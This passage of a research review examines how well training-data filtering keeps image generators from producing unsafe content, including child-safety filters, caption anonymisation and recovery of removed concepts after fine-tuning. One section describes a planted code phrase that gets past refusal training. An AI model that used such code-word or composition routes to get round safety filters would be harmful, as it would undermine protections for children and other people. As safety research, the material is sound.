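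$$q(p) = q_0 + \Delta\,\frac{p^{n}}{h^{n}+p^{n}}$$

where $q(p)$ is the rate of unsafe outputs, $q_0$ = 16.6% is the rate with no flagged images, $\Delta$ = 10.6 points is the most that unsafe images can add, $h$ = 1.2% is the share at which they add half of that, and $n$ = 1.16 sets the steepness. The curve has four adjustable numbers and the seven datasets have only four different shares, so a good fit is no surprise. If the shape is right, though, the images that a filter misses do more damage, one for one, than the ones it catches. That is bad news for the caption filters in the previous section, which missed about a third or more of the images of children.

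### Where do the remaining unsafe outputs come from?

In the main experiment, 16.6% of outputs are still judged unsafe when the training data contain nothing that the filter, LlavaGuard, classifies as unsafe (the 0% dataset). This share is the residual unsafe rate. The most obvious possible explanation is that LlavaGuard missed some unsafe images.

To test this, Friedrich and colleagues ran the three other classifiers over the training images and kept only those that all four classified as safe. This discarded another 14.7% of the images, mostly because LlamaGuard-3 flagged far more than the others. The residual unsafe rate fell to 13.6%. In a smaller comparison with 769,000 images in each dataset, the rate was 13.8% with the four-classifier filter, compared with 15.3% with LlavaGuard alone.

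The researchers argue that missed images cannot explain the residual rate, because at least two of the three extra classifiers flagged only 1.0% of the images that LlavaGuard had passed. But in their own experiment, a 1.2% share of unsafe images added about 4 points, so a hidden 1.0% could plausibly add about 3, which is about as much as the rate fell. The fall could also be chance, since single runs on the ordinary 0% dataset ranged from 11.4% to 20.1%. To explain the remaining 13.6%, however, missed images would have to be much more common than any of these classifiers suggests. The classifiers could all share a blind spot, but LlavaGuard also judged the outputs, so a kind of picture that it never recognises as unsafe would not show up in the output rate either.

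The result might be specific to training on AI-generated pictures. To test this, Friedrich and colleagues took 1.5 million real photographs from MONET, the filtered web dataset described earlier, and removed the 0.9% that LlavaGuard flagged. The model trained on the rest had a residual unsafe rate of 23.1%, well above any of the 0% runs on synthetic images. The smaller dataset does not explain the increase, since training on 769,000 synthetic images gave only 15.3%. A model may learn more about bodies, injuries and weapons from real photographs, but the subjects and captions also differed from those in the synthetic data. At least one of the four classifiers flagged 6.1% of the MONET photographs, although none scored above 0.5 on MONET's own NSFW measures. They did not train a model on only the photographs that passed all four classifiers, so unsafe images that LlavaGuard missed may account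 for some of the 23.1%.

#### The text encoder

None of these filters changed the frozen text encoder, so the "0%" dataset is clean only in its images. To measure the encoder's contribution, the researchers trained the generator again with two other text encoders, CLIP and SafeCLIP. SafeCLIP is a version of CLIP trained further to weaken its links to unsafe concepts.

| Text encoder | 0% unsafe images | 1.2% unsafe images |
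|---|---|---|
| T5-Gemma | 16.6% | 20.6% |
| CLIP | 14.7% | 18.5% |
| SafeCLIP | 9.6% | 13.0% |

Changing the encoder did more than filtering the images. The model trained on unfiltered data with SafeCLIP had a lower unsafe rate (13.0%) than the model trained on filtered data with T5-Gemma (16.6%). Friedrich and colleagues report that SafeCLIP cut the residual unsafe rate by 42%, but the encoders in that comparison differ in architecture as well as safety training. Compared with ordinary CLIP, which has the same architecture, SafeCLIP lowered the rate by about 5 percentage points, or 35%. The gap was similar with unfiltered data, so it is unlikely to be due to chance in one run. SafeCLIP's pictures scored about as well as CLIP's for predicted human preference, though both scored worse than T5-Gemma's.

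Filtering lowered the rate by 3.4 to 4.1 points regardless of the encoder. This suggests that unsafe training images and the encoder contribute separately. The generator learns what unsafe things look like from the images, while the encoder affects how well a prompt can elicit what the generator has learned. A low rate with SafeCLIP might therefore mean that the generator never learned to draw the concept, or only that the test prompts no longer elicit it.

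The researchers also tried to find the unsafe information inside T5-Gemma. They averaged its vectors for 400 unsafe prompts and for 400 safe ones, and took the difference as an "unsafe direction". If $d$ is that direction, scaled to length 1, and $e$ is a vector that the encoder passes to the generator, they replaced $e$ with

$$e' = e - (e\cdot d)\,d$$

which removes the part of $e$ that lies along $d$. They drew 256 prompts 16 times each. The unsafe rate was 15.6% before the change and 16.8% after it, a difference within the margin of error. Removing a random direction gave 15.4%. So the encoder does not carry the concept along one simple direction that a developer could delete. It could still carry it in a more complicated form, such as separate directions for blood, nudity and weapons, and the SafeCLIP result suggests that the encoder does matter.

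#### Combining harmless parts

Friedrich and colleagues conclude that the generator is probably responsible, because it can combine things it learned from safe images. A model that has seen faces, pain and red liquid may be able to draw an injured person without having seen one. They base this mainly on ruling out other explanations, and did not remove particular parts to see whether the ability disappeared. Creţu and colleagues mention a more drastic case, in which developers removed all images of people from a training set and then could not get the model to draw a person.

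The way unsafe outputs are spread across prompts fits this explanation, though it fits others too. When the researchers generated images from the 256 prompts with different random noise, 57% of the prompts never gave an unsafe picture, 2% always did, and about 40% did only some of the time. The model had not learned a fixed list of prompts to answer with unsafe images. A generator three times larger, with 3.6 billion parameters, had a similar residual unsafe rate of 16.3%.

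Some of the residual rate may also come from badly drawn pictures that the classifier wrongly flags as unsafe. A quarter of the way through training, the 0% model had an unsafe rate of 33.5%, almost the same as the 1.2% model's 33.7%. Both rates then fell, and a clear gap opened only later. A partly trained model is unlikely to know more about violence or nudity than a finished one. More likely, the classifier mistook its distorted faces and bodies for injuries or bare skin. In a separate test, Friedrich and colleagues did see an overtrained model produce visual artefacts that set off LlavaGuard. The low rate on ordinary prompts does not rule this out, because a clumsy picture of a hospital bed or a fight is easier to mistake for something unsafe than one of a bowl of fruit. Human labels for a sample of the flagged pictures would help show how much of the 16.6% comes from pictures that are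 actually unsafe.

### Filtering works better for some categories

Filtering reduced nudity the most. Between the 1.2% model and the 0% model, the share of outputs flagged for nudity fell from 4.5% to 2.7%, a drop of 40%. Sexual content fell by 25%, weapons by 21%, and violence by only 9%. Hate and self-harm did not fall, though both were rare enough that small changes mean little.

The number of training images in a category did not predict how much filtering would help. Weapons made up 37.5% of the flagged images but accounted for only 0.8 of the 4.1 points that filtering removed, while nudity made up 27.9% and accounted for 1.8 points. Friedrich and colleagues suggest that a model needs examples to learn what a naked body looks like, whereas hate and humiliation depend on context that it can assemble from ordinary people, gestures and symbols. This fits the results for nudity, hate and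 humiliation, but it explains weapons less well. A gun is as concrete as a naked body, yet the share of outputs flagged for weapons stayed at about 3.7% as the unsafe share of the training data rose from 1.2% to 9.6%.

Public models show a similar division between nudity and other unsafe content. Friedrich and colleagues ran their prompts on 17 generators released between October 2022 and early 2026, and found that the overall unsafe rate rose by about 6 points a year. Hate and self-harm rose fastest, while nudity stayed flat. This may be because developers filter NSFW images and little else, but newer models are also more realistic and better at following prompts, which could raise the rates without any change in the training data.

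All these categories come from the classifiers' policies, not from law. Friedrich and colleagues did not train or test on illegal material, so their rates cannot show how often a filtered model would produce child sexual abuse imagery or sexual images of real people.

### Fine-tuning on safe images

Developers usually fine-tune a generator after pre-training to make its pictures more attractive. Friedrich and colleagues did this with Alchemist, a set of about 3,000 high-quality images that all four classifiers labeled safe. The unsafe rate went up for every model. For the 0% model, it rose from 16.6% to 25.3%, nearly the rate that the model trained on 9.6% unsafe images had before fine-tuning.

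The rate for the model trained on 1.2% unsafe images rose by less, from 20.6% to 26.6%. Filtering lowered the rate by 4 points before fine-tuning, but by only 1.3 points afterwards. The models trained on larger shares of unsafe images still had higher rates, at 29.9% and 32.2%.

The fine-tuning data contained no unsafe images, so the models cannot have learned the concepts from new examples. Friedrich and colleagues think the models became more capable and realistic, which made unsafe pictures easier to recognise. If so, poor drawing may have hidden unsafe content in some of the earlier pictures, as well as causing false alarms in others. Overtraining is a less likely cause. The main fine-tuning run went through the small dataset about 1,600 times, but a run one-twentieth as long raised the 0% model's rate by the same 8.7 points.

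SafeCLIP did not prevent the increase. In the shorter run, fine-tuning raised the share of unsafe outputs from 9.2% to 18.6% for the model with filtered images and SafeCLIP, and from 15.8% to 24.5% for the one with filtered images and T5-Gemma. SafeCLIP kept most of its advantage over T5-Gemma.

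## Can a model rebuild a removed concept from parts, leftovers or brief retraining?

In the settings researchers have tested, image generators can often rebuild a removed concept. They can combine things they learned separately, learn from examples the filter missed, and recover most of the concept after brief fine-tuning. The most direct evidence comes from Creţu and colleagues, who filtered images of children out of two training sets and used "a child wearing glasses" as a harmless stand-in for abuse imagery. After filtering, 12 or fewer prompts were enough to produce a picture of a child wearing glasses with 95% probability. Fine-tuning on 1,000 images removed most of the remaining protection.

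### Drawing two learned concepts together

Composition means combining concepts that a model learned from separate examples. A generator that has seen green lizards and blue cars may be able to draw a blue lizard, but this does not always work. Okawa, Lubana and colleagues (2023) show in *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively* that Stable Diffusion 2.1 easily recolours lizards and goldfish but fails with a panda, changing the background or the lighting instead. They suspect that the model had never seen pandas in different colours.

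Researchers trained small diffusion models on 5,000 computer-drawn images, because nobody knows exactly which combinations appear in a web-scale dataset. Each image showed a circle or a triangle that was red or blue and large or small. The models saw four of the eight possible combinations during training. They learned to draw three of the others after about 20 passes through the data. The last one differed from every training example in at least two properties, and the models learned it suddenly at around the 40th pass.

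Okawa and colleagues explain the delay with a simple model. Suppose a combination needs $n$ separate skills, and at each training step the model has a chance $p$ of picking up any skill it still lacks. After $t$ steps, the probability that it has all of them is

$$P = \left(1-(1-p)^t\right)^n.$$

With $p = 0.1$ and $n = 3$, the model has a 41% chance of having learned a given skill after 5 steps but only a 7% chance of having learned all three. After 20 steps, these chances rise to 88% and 68%. If large generators behave the same way, a safety test halfway through training could miss a combination that the finished model draws easily.

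Sethi, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?*, tested how many pairings of shape and colour a model must see in training to draw the others. The training pictures included all four shapes and all eight colours, but only some of the 32 possible pairings. With 11 pairings in training (about a third), the models drew the right shape in 93% of tests on unseen pairings and the right colour in 95%. With three-quarters of the pairings, they got both right every time. Showing more images of each pairing without adding new pairings brought no consistent gain.

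Other pairs of properties were harder. Models trained on a quarter of the shape and position combinations drew the right shape in only 13% of the unseen ones, but training on three-quarters raised this to 100%. Models never did well with shape and number, and even when trained on three-quarters of the combinations, they got the shape right 10% of the time and the number 46%. This was mostly because they drew objects touching each other and the scoring software merged them into one.

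The colour-and-shape result is discouraging for safety filters, because deleting a harmful combination removes one pairing but leaves each of its parts in many others. The same experiments suggest that deleting one of the parts works better, since the models combined familiar values fairly well but did poorly with values far outside their training data. For example, models trained on circles with a radius of up to 20 pixels could draw circles with a radius of up to 24 pixels, but failed from 27 pixels onwards.

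These experiments used tiny models and geometric shapes, and both groups warn against applying the results directly to large generators. *What Drives Compositional Generalization in Visual Generative Models?* (2025) found that models trained to predict continuous values combine concepts much better than models trained to choose from a fixed set of image tokens. Diffusion models normally predict continuous values, while Chameleon, the unified model described earlier, chooses from fixed tokens. Models also combined concepts better when the training images had complete and precise descriptions. This suggests that the recaptioning developers do to improve quality could also make a generator better at unwanted combinations, though nobody has tested that on unsafe concepts.

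### Filtering a component of the harmful concept

Child-safety organisations ask developers to remove more than illegal images because a model can combine concepts it learned separately, which is known as composition. Thorn, a non-profit that develops technology against child sexual abuse, says in *Safety by Design for Generative AI* (2024) that a model may combine adult sexual content with ordinary depictions of children. It therefore recommends keeping the two apart in training data for open-source image, video and audio generators, and cites Okawa and colleagues in support. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Stability AI were among the companies that joined Thorn's initiative (Polgar, 2024, *All Tech Is Human Partners with Thorn and Leading Tech Companies*). A year and a half later, Thorn's *Safety by Design* (2025) still described composition as "a real risk" and called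 on more companies to address it.

A developer can filter out images of children or images of sexually explicit conduct, and either filter also removes the illegal images that combine the two. Creţu and colleagues chose to filter children because "a person under 18" is easier to define than "sexually explicit conduct". They also filtered statues and drawings of children, since a model might learn a child's proportions from a statue and apply them to a photographic scene.

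OpenAI had tried a far broader filter on the training data for GLIDE, an early text-to-image model. *GLIDE* (2021) reports that the developers gathered several hundred million images and removed those containing people, along with some violent images and hate symbols. They trained a version with 300 million parameters on the rest and tested it with adversarial prompts, none of which produced a recognisable human. The developers concluded that their filter had missed few images of people, though the model's small size may also have contributed to the result.

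The protection weakened when a CLIP model trained on unfiltered data steered the image generation. Together, the two models produced some recognisable facial expressions and hateful imagery. The same CLIP model gave images of about the same quality when it steered a different public generator, so much of the missing knowledge probably came from CLIP. This is an early example of the problem with frozen text encoders.

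GLIDE's filter also left the model much worse at drawing unusual combinations, such as a hedgehog using a calculator, than a model of the same size trained on the full dataset. A generator that cannot draw people would also be little use to most customers. Creţu and colleagues wanted to know whether a narrower filter could prevent the harm and leave the model more useful.

### The experiment with glasses

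Testing the real harm would be illegal and unethical, so the researchers used a child wearing glasses as a substitute, because glasses can also change how recognisable a person is and whether they look like a child. They trained models with the Stable Diffusion 1 design on CC3M and LAION-Face, the two collections from their detector benchmark. For each collection, they trained one model on all the images and another on the filtered set, with the same starting weights, data order and random noise. As is usual, they trained only the denoising network. The filtered sets still contained the images of children that the filter had missed.

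For the main tests, 1,135 people recruited online judged the generated pictures without knowing the purpose of the study. At least three people rated each picture on a seven-point scale, from −3 (very confident that it did not show a child wearing glasses) to 3 (very confident that it did). The success rate $r$ for a single prompt was the share of all ratings that were 1 or higher.

From this rate, the researchers calculated how many prompts someone would need. If each attempt succeeds with probability $r$, then $n$ independent attempts all fail with probability $(1-r)^n$. The difficulty $Q_\alpha$ is the number of attempts needed to succeed at least once with probability $\alpha$ or more:

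$$Q_\alpha = \min\{\,n : 1-(1-r)^n \ge \alpha\,\}.$$

If $r = 0.25$ and $\alpha = 0.95$, ten attempts give a probability of $1 - 0.75^{10} \approx 0.944$, just below $\alpha$. Eleven give $1 - 0.75^{11} \approx 0.958$, so the difficulty is 11. When $r$ is small, the difficulty is roughly $3/r$, so a filter would have to reduce $r$ to about 0.3% before someone needed 1,000 prompts.

The table compares the filtered models with the unfiltered ones. The estimated changes in confidence and age account for differences in picture quality and style. In "automated search", software looked for more effective prompts.

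| Training data | Test of the filtered model | Change in raters' confidence | Prompts needed | Perceived age compared with unfiltered model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC3M | Ordinary prompts | −2.4 points | 12 | 7.9 years older |
| CC3M | Automated search | −1.9 points | 9 | 6.5 years older |
| CC3M | After fine-tuning | −0.9 points | 1 more than unfiltered | 2.6 years older |
| LAION-Face | Ordinary prompts | −2.1 points | 9 | 7.3 years older |
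| LAION-Face | Automated search | −1.8 points | 7 | 6.6 years older |
| LAION-Face | After fine-tuning | −0.4 points | Same as unfiltered | 3.3 years older |

Filtering clearly had an effect. The drop of more than two points on a seven-point scale is large, and with ordinary prompts the average perceived age of the people in the pictures rose from about 7 to about 15. But 12 prompts is a very low barrier. It corresponds to a success rate of between 22% and 24%, and a generator needs only seconds for each picture. Creţu and colleagues suggest that a developer might aim for a defence that would take something like 20 years of trying to defeat.

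The prompt count understates the filter's effect. It treats pictures of people who look 16 and 6 the same, and many of the filtered models' successes looked close to 18. With a lower age limit, the filtered models would need more prompts. The count also treats a picture as a full success when a rater is only slightly confident. These choices are reasonable for a legal definition that covers everyone under 18, but a count of 12 prompts does not mean that a filtered model works as well as the original.

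### Are the leftover images to blame?

The filtered models were still trained on images of thousands of children, some of them presumably wearing glasses. The experiment therefore can't show whether the models composed the concept from parts or learned it from images that the filter missed. The older faces are consistent with both explanations, because the models may have extrapolated from adults to younger ages, or the filter may have missed teenagers more often than small children.

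How much leftover examples matter depends on how many a model needs to learn the concept. Okawa and colleagues found that their model needed about 10 examples of a new combination to learn to change a shape's colour, and more to learn to change the shape itself. They argued that filters may not have to be perfect, as long as fewer examples remain than the model needs.

Verma, Rassin and colleagues (2024), in *How Many Van Goghs Does It Take to Van Gogh?*, looked for a similar threshold in three versions of Stable Diffusion. They estimated how often various celebrities, politicians and art styles appeared in the training data, then generated 1,000 pictures for each and compared them with the training images. Imitation began at between 200 and 600 training images, depending on the model and the subject.

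This method compares different people within one model instead of training the same model with more or fewer pictures of one person, which Verma and colleagues estimated could cost $10 million for a single concept. The comparison works only if all faces are about equally easy to learn and each picture is equally useful. The threshold applies to recognisable individuals and styles, so it may not hold for a broad category such as children.

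As a rough guide, though, 600 is far below the number of images that current filters leave behind. CC3M contained an estimated 160,600 images of children. To leave only 600, a filter would have to detect 99.6% of them, compared with a detection rate of 93.9% for the best filter that Creţu and colleagues tested. The required rate rises to 99.99% for LAION-Face, which contained about 4.1 million images of children.

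A threshold of a few hundred images is compatible with the experiment in the previous section, even though the first unsafe images did the most damage there. The smallest non-zero share that Friedrich and colleagues tested at full dataset size was 0.6%, or roughly 48,000 images, so their results could not have revealed a threshold that low. Their residual unsafe rate also shows why keeping the number of unsafe images low may not be enough.

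### What brief retraining restores

Fine-tuning on 1,000 images of children brought the filtered models almost back to the level of the unfiltered ones. The CC3M model needed one more prompt than its unfiltered counterpart, and the LAION-Face model needed no more, though the people in the pictures still looked about three years older. Creţu and colleagues argue that a secure open model should be about as hard to adapt as to train from scratch, but the fine-tuning took a tiny fraction of the five days spent on the original training.

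Filtering made no significant difference when the researchers adapted the models to depict a specific person. That test was much smaller, with 120 pictures and five raters from the team, so it could have missed a modest effect.

To test whether a perfect filter would have held up better, the researchers used a harmless concept that the model could not have seen in training. Stable Diffusion 1.4 came out before the Pokémon character Sprigatito appeared in November 2022, so its training data contained no pictures of the character. The model did not draw Sprigatito when prompted with its name or with any of 20 written descriptions. After fine-tuning on 200 pictures, 87 out of 100 generated images showed Sprigatito wearing glasses.

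The character's name mattered. "Gatito" is Spanish for "little cat", which the text encoder may already have known. When the character had a scrambled name instead, the model learned it and could place it in a forest, but could not reliably put glasses on it. Further training closed the gap, with a success rate of 85 out of 100. So existing knowledge in the text encoder can make a missing visual concept easier to use, but the model can also learn to use the concept without it.

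A cartoon cat is probably an easy case, because Stable Diffusion had presumably seen many cats and other Pokémon. One of the researchers also judged all the results. Still, the test shows that complete absence from the training data does not make a concept hard to learn later.

Fine-tuning doesn't always succeed. Okawa and colleagues trained a model on a deliberately awkward set of shapes, and it drew small triangles when they asked for small circles. Fine-tuning it on one missing combination did not correct the mistake, and adding others overwrote things it had already learned. But their model was originally trained on only four combinations. A model trained on millions of varied pictures has far more related knowledge, which may explain why the Pokémon was much easier to add.

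### Damage to harmless concepts

Removing a component also removes whatever tends to appear beside it, and the filter that Creţu and colleagues used discarded many harmless pictures. Even so, a standard measure of overall picture quality changed significantly in only two comparisons. To look more closely, the researchers asked each model for 50 pictures of a playground, a woman and a mother.

The LAION-Face model became much worse at drawing playgrounds, and raters' confidence that they were seeing one fell by 2.3 points. The CC3M model showed no significant drop. LAION-Face contains only images in which software detected a face, and most faces at a playground are children's, so the filter probably removed most of the playgrounds too. In CC3M, 58% of the images contain no people, which left enough images of empty playgrounds for the model to learn from.

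Mothers became easier to recognise in the CC3M model's pictures, perhaps because fewer children appeared beside them, but the mothers also looked 12.5 years older. In the LAION-Face model's pictures, mothers looked 8.8 years older, and pictures of mothers and women more often resembled paintings. Testing only whether the model can draw a mother would not reveal these changes.

A more precise filter did not solve the problem. On LAION-Face, one filter wrongly flagged 7.8% of images without a child instead of 18.1%, with almost the same detection rate. The generated mothers no longer looked significantly older, but the playgrounds were still poor. On CC3M, a more precise filter created a new problem with playgrounds and made the mothers look more like paintings. Some of the damage therefore comes from removing images of children, not just from false alarms. A larger dataset would leave more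 playgrounds to learn from, but it would not correct a lopsided selection of mothers.

### How far a stand-in and small models can support the conclusion

Creţu and colleagues conclude that current child filtering gives limited protection to closed models, which people can use only through a company's service, and none to open models, which anyone can download and retrain. Strong evidence shows that their filter did not stop their models from drawing the stand-in for abuse imagery. Extending the conclusion to abuse imagery itself requires two further assumptions.

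One assumption is that glasses are a fair substitute for abuse imagery. Glasses are a small addition to a face, and children wearing them are common in ordinary photographs. Abuse imagery involves bodies and poses that the experiment did not cover, and most of the experiment's pictures showed clothed people or only faces. In the experiments with shapes, results differed greatly between pairs of properties, so success with glasses does not show how well a model would handle a harder combination. A model could need many more prompts to produce abuse imagery than to produce a child wearing glasses.

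The other assumption is that larger models would be easier to misuse. The researchers expect this because a filter with a fixed detection rate misses more images in a larger dataset, and larger models generalise better. They point out that the LAION-Face model needed fewer prompts than the CC3M model. But LAION-Face also contains only pictures with faces, and the filter caught a smaller share of the children in it. The general argument is plausible, but this comparison adds little support because any of these differences could explain the result.

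Filtering an open model's training data can still have a practical effect, so "no protection" is also too strong. People made far fewer explicit adaptations of Stable Diffusion 2 than of version 1, though they could retrain both, and filtering may have been one reason. Filtering can discourage people who would rather use a more convenient model. It protects much less against someone willing to retrain the model, and the Pokémon test suggests that a better detector alone would not change that. The company behind a closed model can add other defences and limit retraining, so a filter that makes each attempt less likely to succeed may be worth more there than in this experiment, which tested filtering on its own.

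## If captions are filtered but the images stay, what does the model keep?

The model can keep most of what it learned from the images and lose mainly the link to the missing word. The closest test so far is *Pristine Models* (Rajan, Singh and colleagues, 2026), which trained an image generator on pictures whose captions never named the restricted objects. Prompts that named an object produced it 3% of the time, but prompts that described its appearance produced it 30% of the time. With the same descriptions, a model trained on full captions produced it 40% of the time. The objects were harmless, such as coffee pots, and the researchers removed the names directly instead of running a real caption filter.

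### Where the claim comes from

Aerni and colleagues wrote in October 2025 that filtering pre-training data in only one modality "could cause unsafe concepts to persist in a model's memories". They attributed this to modal aphasia, in which a model can draw something accurately from memory but fails to describe it in words. They had observed this with film posters, invented faces and abstract shapes. In their example, a developer tries to stop an image generator from producing nudity by deleting every image whose caption contains a term for it. Explicit images with other captions stay in the dataset, and the model may learn to draw nudity from them.

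That leak can happen in any text-to-image model, with or without modal aphasia, even one that cannot write, because caption filters miss many images (41% of those showing children, in the best case on CC3M). Modal aphasia adds a separate risk that a developer will question the finished model in text, get poor answers about the concept, and wrongly conclude that the filter worked. Safeguards that act only on text, such as training a model to refuse certain requests, might also fail to cover what the model can draw.

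Aerni and colleagues tested only the refusal safeguard. None of their experiments filters training data, so their statement about filtering is a prediction.

### The refusal experiment

In the experiment described earlier, Janus-Pro learned to draw feet for the phrase "secondary balance units" and then learned to refuse requests for feet. The researchers used 50 stock photos and chose the phrase as a stand-in for a code word because it returned fewer than ten Google results.

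In the first stage of training, they mixed in 32 unrelated images for every photograph of feet so that the model could still draw other things. In the second stage, they trained it on 110 requests for feet, each followed by the same refusal, and 110 harmless requests, each followed by agreement and the start of an image. The requests for feet included deliberate misspellings but not the code phrase, since the imagined developer does not know about it.

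To measure refusals, they used two prompts with the ordinary word and two with the code phrase, and ran each one 512 times. They repeated the whole procedure with three random seeds. The models never refused a harmless request. On average, they refused the ordinary word 89% of the time and the code phrase 24% of the time, but the code phrase results varied widely between runs. Two of the three models never refused it, so the third must have refused it about 72% of the time. A developer who did not know the phrase could not tell whether their model would refuse it.

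The researchers bypassed the refusal and had another AI model count only the pictures that clearly showed feet. They found that the refusal training had not reduced the models' ability to draw feet.

This experiment tests refusal training after the researchers had deliberately planted an association. They did not remove pictures of feet from the data, and Janus-Pro had probably seen many during its original training, so the result cannot show whether a caption filter would have left the model able to draw feet. It does illustrate how refusals trained on a concept's familiar name may not cover the concept if it survives filtering under an unfamiliar one.

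Even that may have little to do with images. A text-only chatbot could learn to refuse questions about a poison under its usual name and still answer them under a code name. The researchers measured only refusals and drawings. To show that modal aphasia was responsible, they would also have had to ask the models what "secondary balance units" meant and check whether models that answered correctly refused more often.

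Some later evidence suggests that refusal training works differently for text and images. *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (2026) examined ten vision-language models and found that refusals of harmful text depended mainly on about 88 neurons, or 0.01% of the total. For harmful images, the study could confirm at most nine such neurons, and the safety signal was spread across at least 50 directions in the models' internal states. The paper recommends applying safety training directly to visual representations. But these models receive images and answer in text, so the finding may not carry over to models that generate images.

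### Training on pictures without their names

Rajan and colleagues came closer to testing the claim about filtering, but they trained the relevant model only as a comparison for their own method, which confines restricted knowledge to a removable part of the network. They used ImageNet, which has about a million photographs in 1,000 classes. They called 131 dog-related classes "safe" and the other 869 "unsafe", so classes such as garbage trucks, daisies and green snakes stood in for forbidden content.

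ImageNet has class labels but no captions, so the researchers had a vision-language model write a caption of about 40 words for each photograph. A language model then split each caption in two. One part held only the name, such as "A common iguana." The other kept the rest of the scene and replaced the name with "the object". The language model was also told to leave out synonyms and broader words such as "animal" but keep details of appearance, so the anonymised iguana caption still mentions a scaly head, a spiky crest and a large cheek scale.

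The anonymised model trained on every photograph, but for the unsafe classes it received only the captions without names. The table compares it with two models of the same basic design, one trained only on the dog-related images and the other on all the images with their full captions. The scores are for unsafe classes, so lower is safer.

| Training data | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
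| Safe images only | 0.00 | 0.60 | 0.05 |
| All images, with unsafe captions anonymised | 0.03 | 0.76 | 0.44 |
| All images, with full captions | 0.56 | 0.80 | 0.81 |

Accuracy here is a version of the name test. The researchers wrote ten prompts for each class, each naming the object and specifying a plain background so that the surroundings would not reveal what it was. An image classifier then labelled each picture, and accuracy is the share of pictures whose top label matched the prompt. By this measure, anonymising the captions worked almost as well as deleting the images.

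Precision and recall compare a set of generated pictures, $G$, with a set of real photographs of the unsafe classes, $R$. Software converts every image into a vector and draws a ball $B$ around it that reaches as far as a nearby image from the same set. The two measures are

$$\text{precision} = \frac{|\{g\in G : g\in B(r)\ \text{for some}\ r\in R\}|}{|G|}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{|\{r\in R : r\in B(g)\ \text{for some}\ g\in G\}|}{|R|}.$$

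Precision is the share of generated pictures that resemble at least one real photograph, and recall is the share of real photographs that at least one generated picture resembles. A model that drew the same realistic garbage truck every time would have high precision and very low recall.

Precision is weak evidence of whether the concept survived. The model trained only on dog-related images scored 0.60 without any training photographs from the unsafe classes, probably because the lighting, grass and backgrounds in its images looked realistic. Recall separates the models better. The anonymised model's 0.44 is about halfway between the other two, which suggests that it kept much of the variety in the unsafe photographs. But some of that variety must come from settings and materials, because the researchers' own method had a recall of 0.22 with an accuracy of zero.

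#### Descriptions instead of names

The clearest evidence comes from prompts that describe an object without naming it. Rajan and colleagues wrote 15 of these for each class, such as "a small, glossy red insect with black spots" for a ladybird, and used the same classifier to check the pictures. The anonymised model generated the intended object for 29.84% of the unsafe prompts, compared with 40.21% for the model trained on full captions.

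Anonymising the captions therefore removed about 95% of the model's ability to draw an object from its name but only about a quarter of its ability to draw one from a description. Few of the successes with descriptions are likely to be luck, because a generator trained only on the safe images succeeded with just 2.8% of the descriptions in a separate comparison using an older model design.

Lu and colleagues' tests of concept erasure, described earlier, gave a similar result. One edited model rarely drew the erased concept when given its name but often did when given an optimised input. The anonymised model needs only a description, which anyone who knows what a ladybird looks like can write. Some image generators also use a language model to rewrite users' prompts before drawing. A rewriter that turned a name into a detailed description could unintentionally restore access to the object,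 though Rajan and colleagues did not test this on the anonymised model.

A developer who tested only names might even prefer anonymising captions to deleting images. The anonymised model drew the right class for 87% of the safe prompts, compared with 79% for the model trained only on safe images, so the additional photographs seem to have helped. Rajan and colleagues combine performance on safe classes, $x$, with suppression of unsafe ones, $y$, in a balanced score

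$$H(x,y)=\frac{2xy}{x+y}.$$

When the score is calculated with accuracy, the anonymised model gets 0.92 (from $x=0.87$ and $y=1-0.03=0.97$) and safe-only training gets 0.88. Safe-only training scores higher when recall is used instead, with 0.70 compared to 0.58 for the anonymised model.

#### How closely this resembles a caption filter

A real caption filter deletes the pairs it catches, so the only unsafe images left in the training data are those it missed. The anonymised dataset resembles those leftovers because none of its captions names the object, but it contains every unsafe image. About 87% of the ImageNet classes counted as unsafe, whereas LlavaGuard flagged 1.2% of the images in Friedrich and colleagues' collection. After ordinary filtering, a model would have far fewer unsafe examples and might learn the concept less well.

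The captions were also unusually informative. A model can learn from the iguana caption that "spiky crest" goes with a particular shape. A web caption that passes a filter may say only "my weekend purchase", which gives the model no description to connect with the rifle in the picture. A model trained on filtered web data may therefore succeed less than 30% of the time. The 30% figure is more relevant to developers who recaption their images in detail and then delete forbidden words from the new captions, because their data would be almost the same kind as the data behind that figure.

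The experiment may in one respect make caption filtering look more effective than it is. The researchers aimed to remove every name from the captions, but on the web, captions for some unsafe images use a synonym, a code word or a name in another language. A filter that misses these terms leaves part of the link between word and picture in place.

The choice of concepts also matters. The experiment tested concepts such as iguanas and coffee pots, which have distinctive shapes that a classifier can recognise and can often be identified from a short description. Violence and humiliation depend more on what is happening in a scene, and the experiment did not test how easily a description could elicit them from a model that never learned the usual words.

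### Objects that captions never mention

Most captions leave out some of what is in the picture, and there is older evidence that models learn these unmentioned things too. In *Déjà vu Memorization in Vision–Language Models*, Jayaraman, Guo and Chaudhuri (2024) tested whether CLIP models remember more about the objects in particular training images than the caption or general knowledge would suggest.

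One test of memorization compares two models trained on separate sets of image-caption pairs. Given a caption from a pair that only the first model was trained on, each model retrieves the closest matches from a third set of images. The test then measures how many of the objects in the original training image also appear in the retrieved images. If the first model's results contain more of those objects than the second's, the first model has probably retained information about that particular image.

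With 10 million training pairs for each model, the model that had seen the pair had higher precision (the fraction of retrieved objects that were in the original image) more often than the other model. The share of pairs for which its precision was higher was 9.1 percentage points larger than the share for which it was lower. Memorisation was very uneven. For the ten most strongly memorised pairs, the first model's precision and recall could exceed the second's by more than 0.3.

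This can happen because CLIP's training pulls the vector of a caption towards the vector of its image, which contains information about everything visible. A filter would not flag the caption "my weekend purchase", but if a model memorises it paired with a photo of a rifle, the caption's vector may end up closer to pictures of rifles. CLIP does not generate images, so the retrieval test cannot show that a generator would produce the rifle. Stable Diffusion 1 uses a CLIP text encoder, which could in principle pass on such an association, but Jayaraman and colleagues did not test this.

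The method also deliberately excludes general knowledge. If both models have learned from other pictures that hunters carry rifles, both will retrieve rifles for a caption about hunting, and the difference between them will be zero. That makes sense for measuring memorisation, but it leaves out the knowledge that matters most for a safety filter, because someone who wants a picture of a gun usually does not need the gun from a particular training photograph.

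Memorisation also fell as the training set grew from 1 million to 50 million pairs. Kokhlikyan, Jayaraman and colleagues later found a way to estimate memorisation in a trained model without training a second one. Publicly released models typically memorised less overall than similar models trained on part of the same data. Very large models may therefore keep fewer details of individual uncaptioned objects, while still learning a concept that appears in thousands of the images left after filtering.

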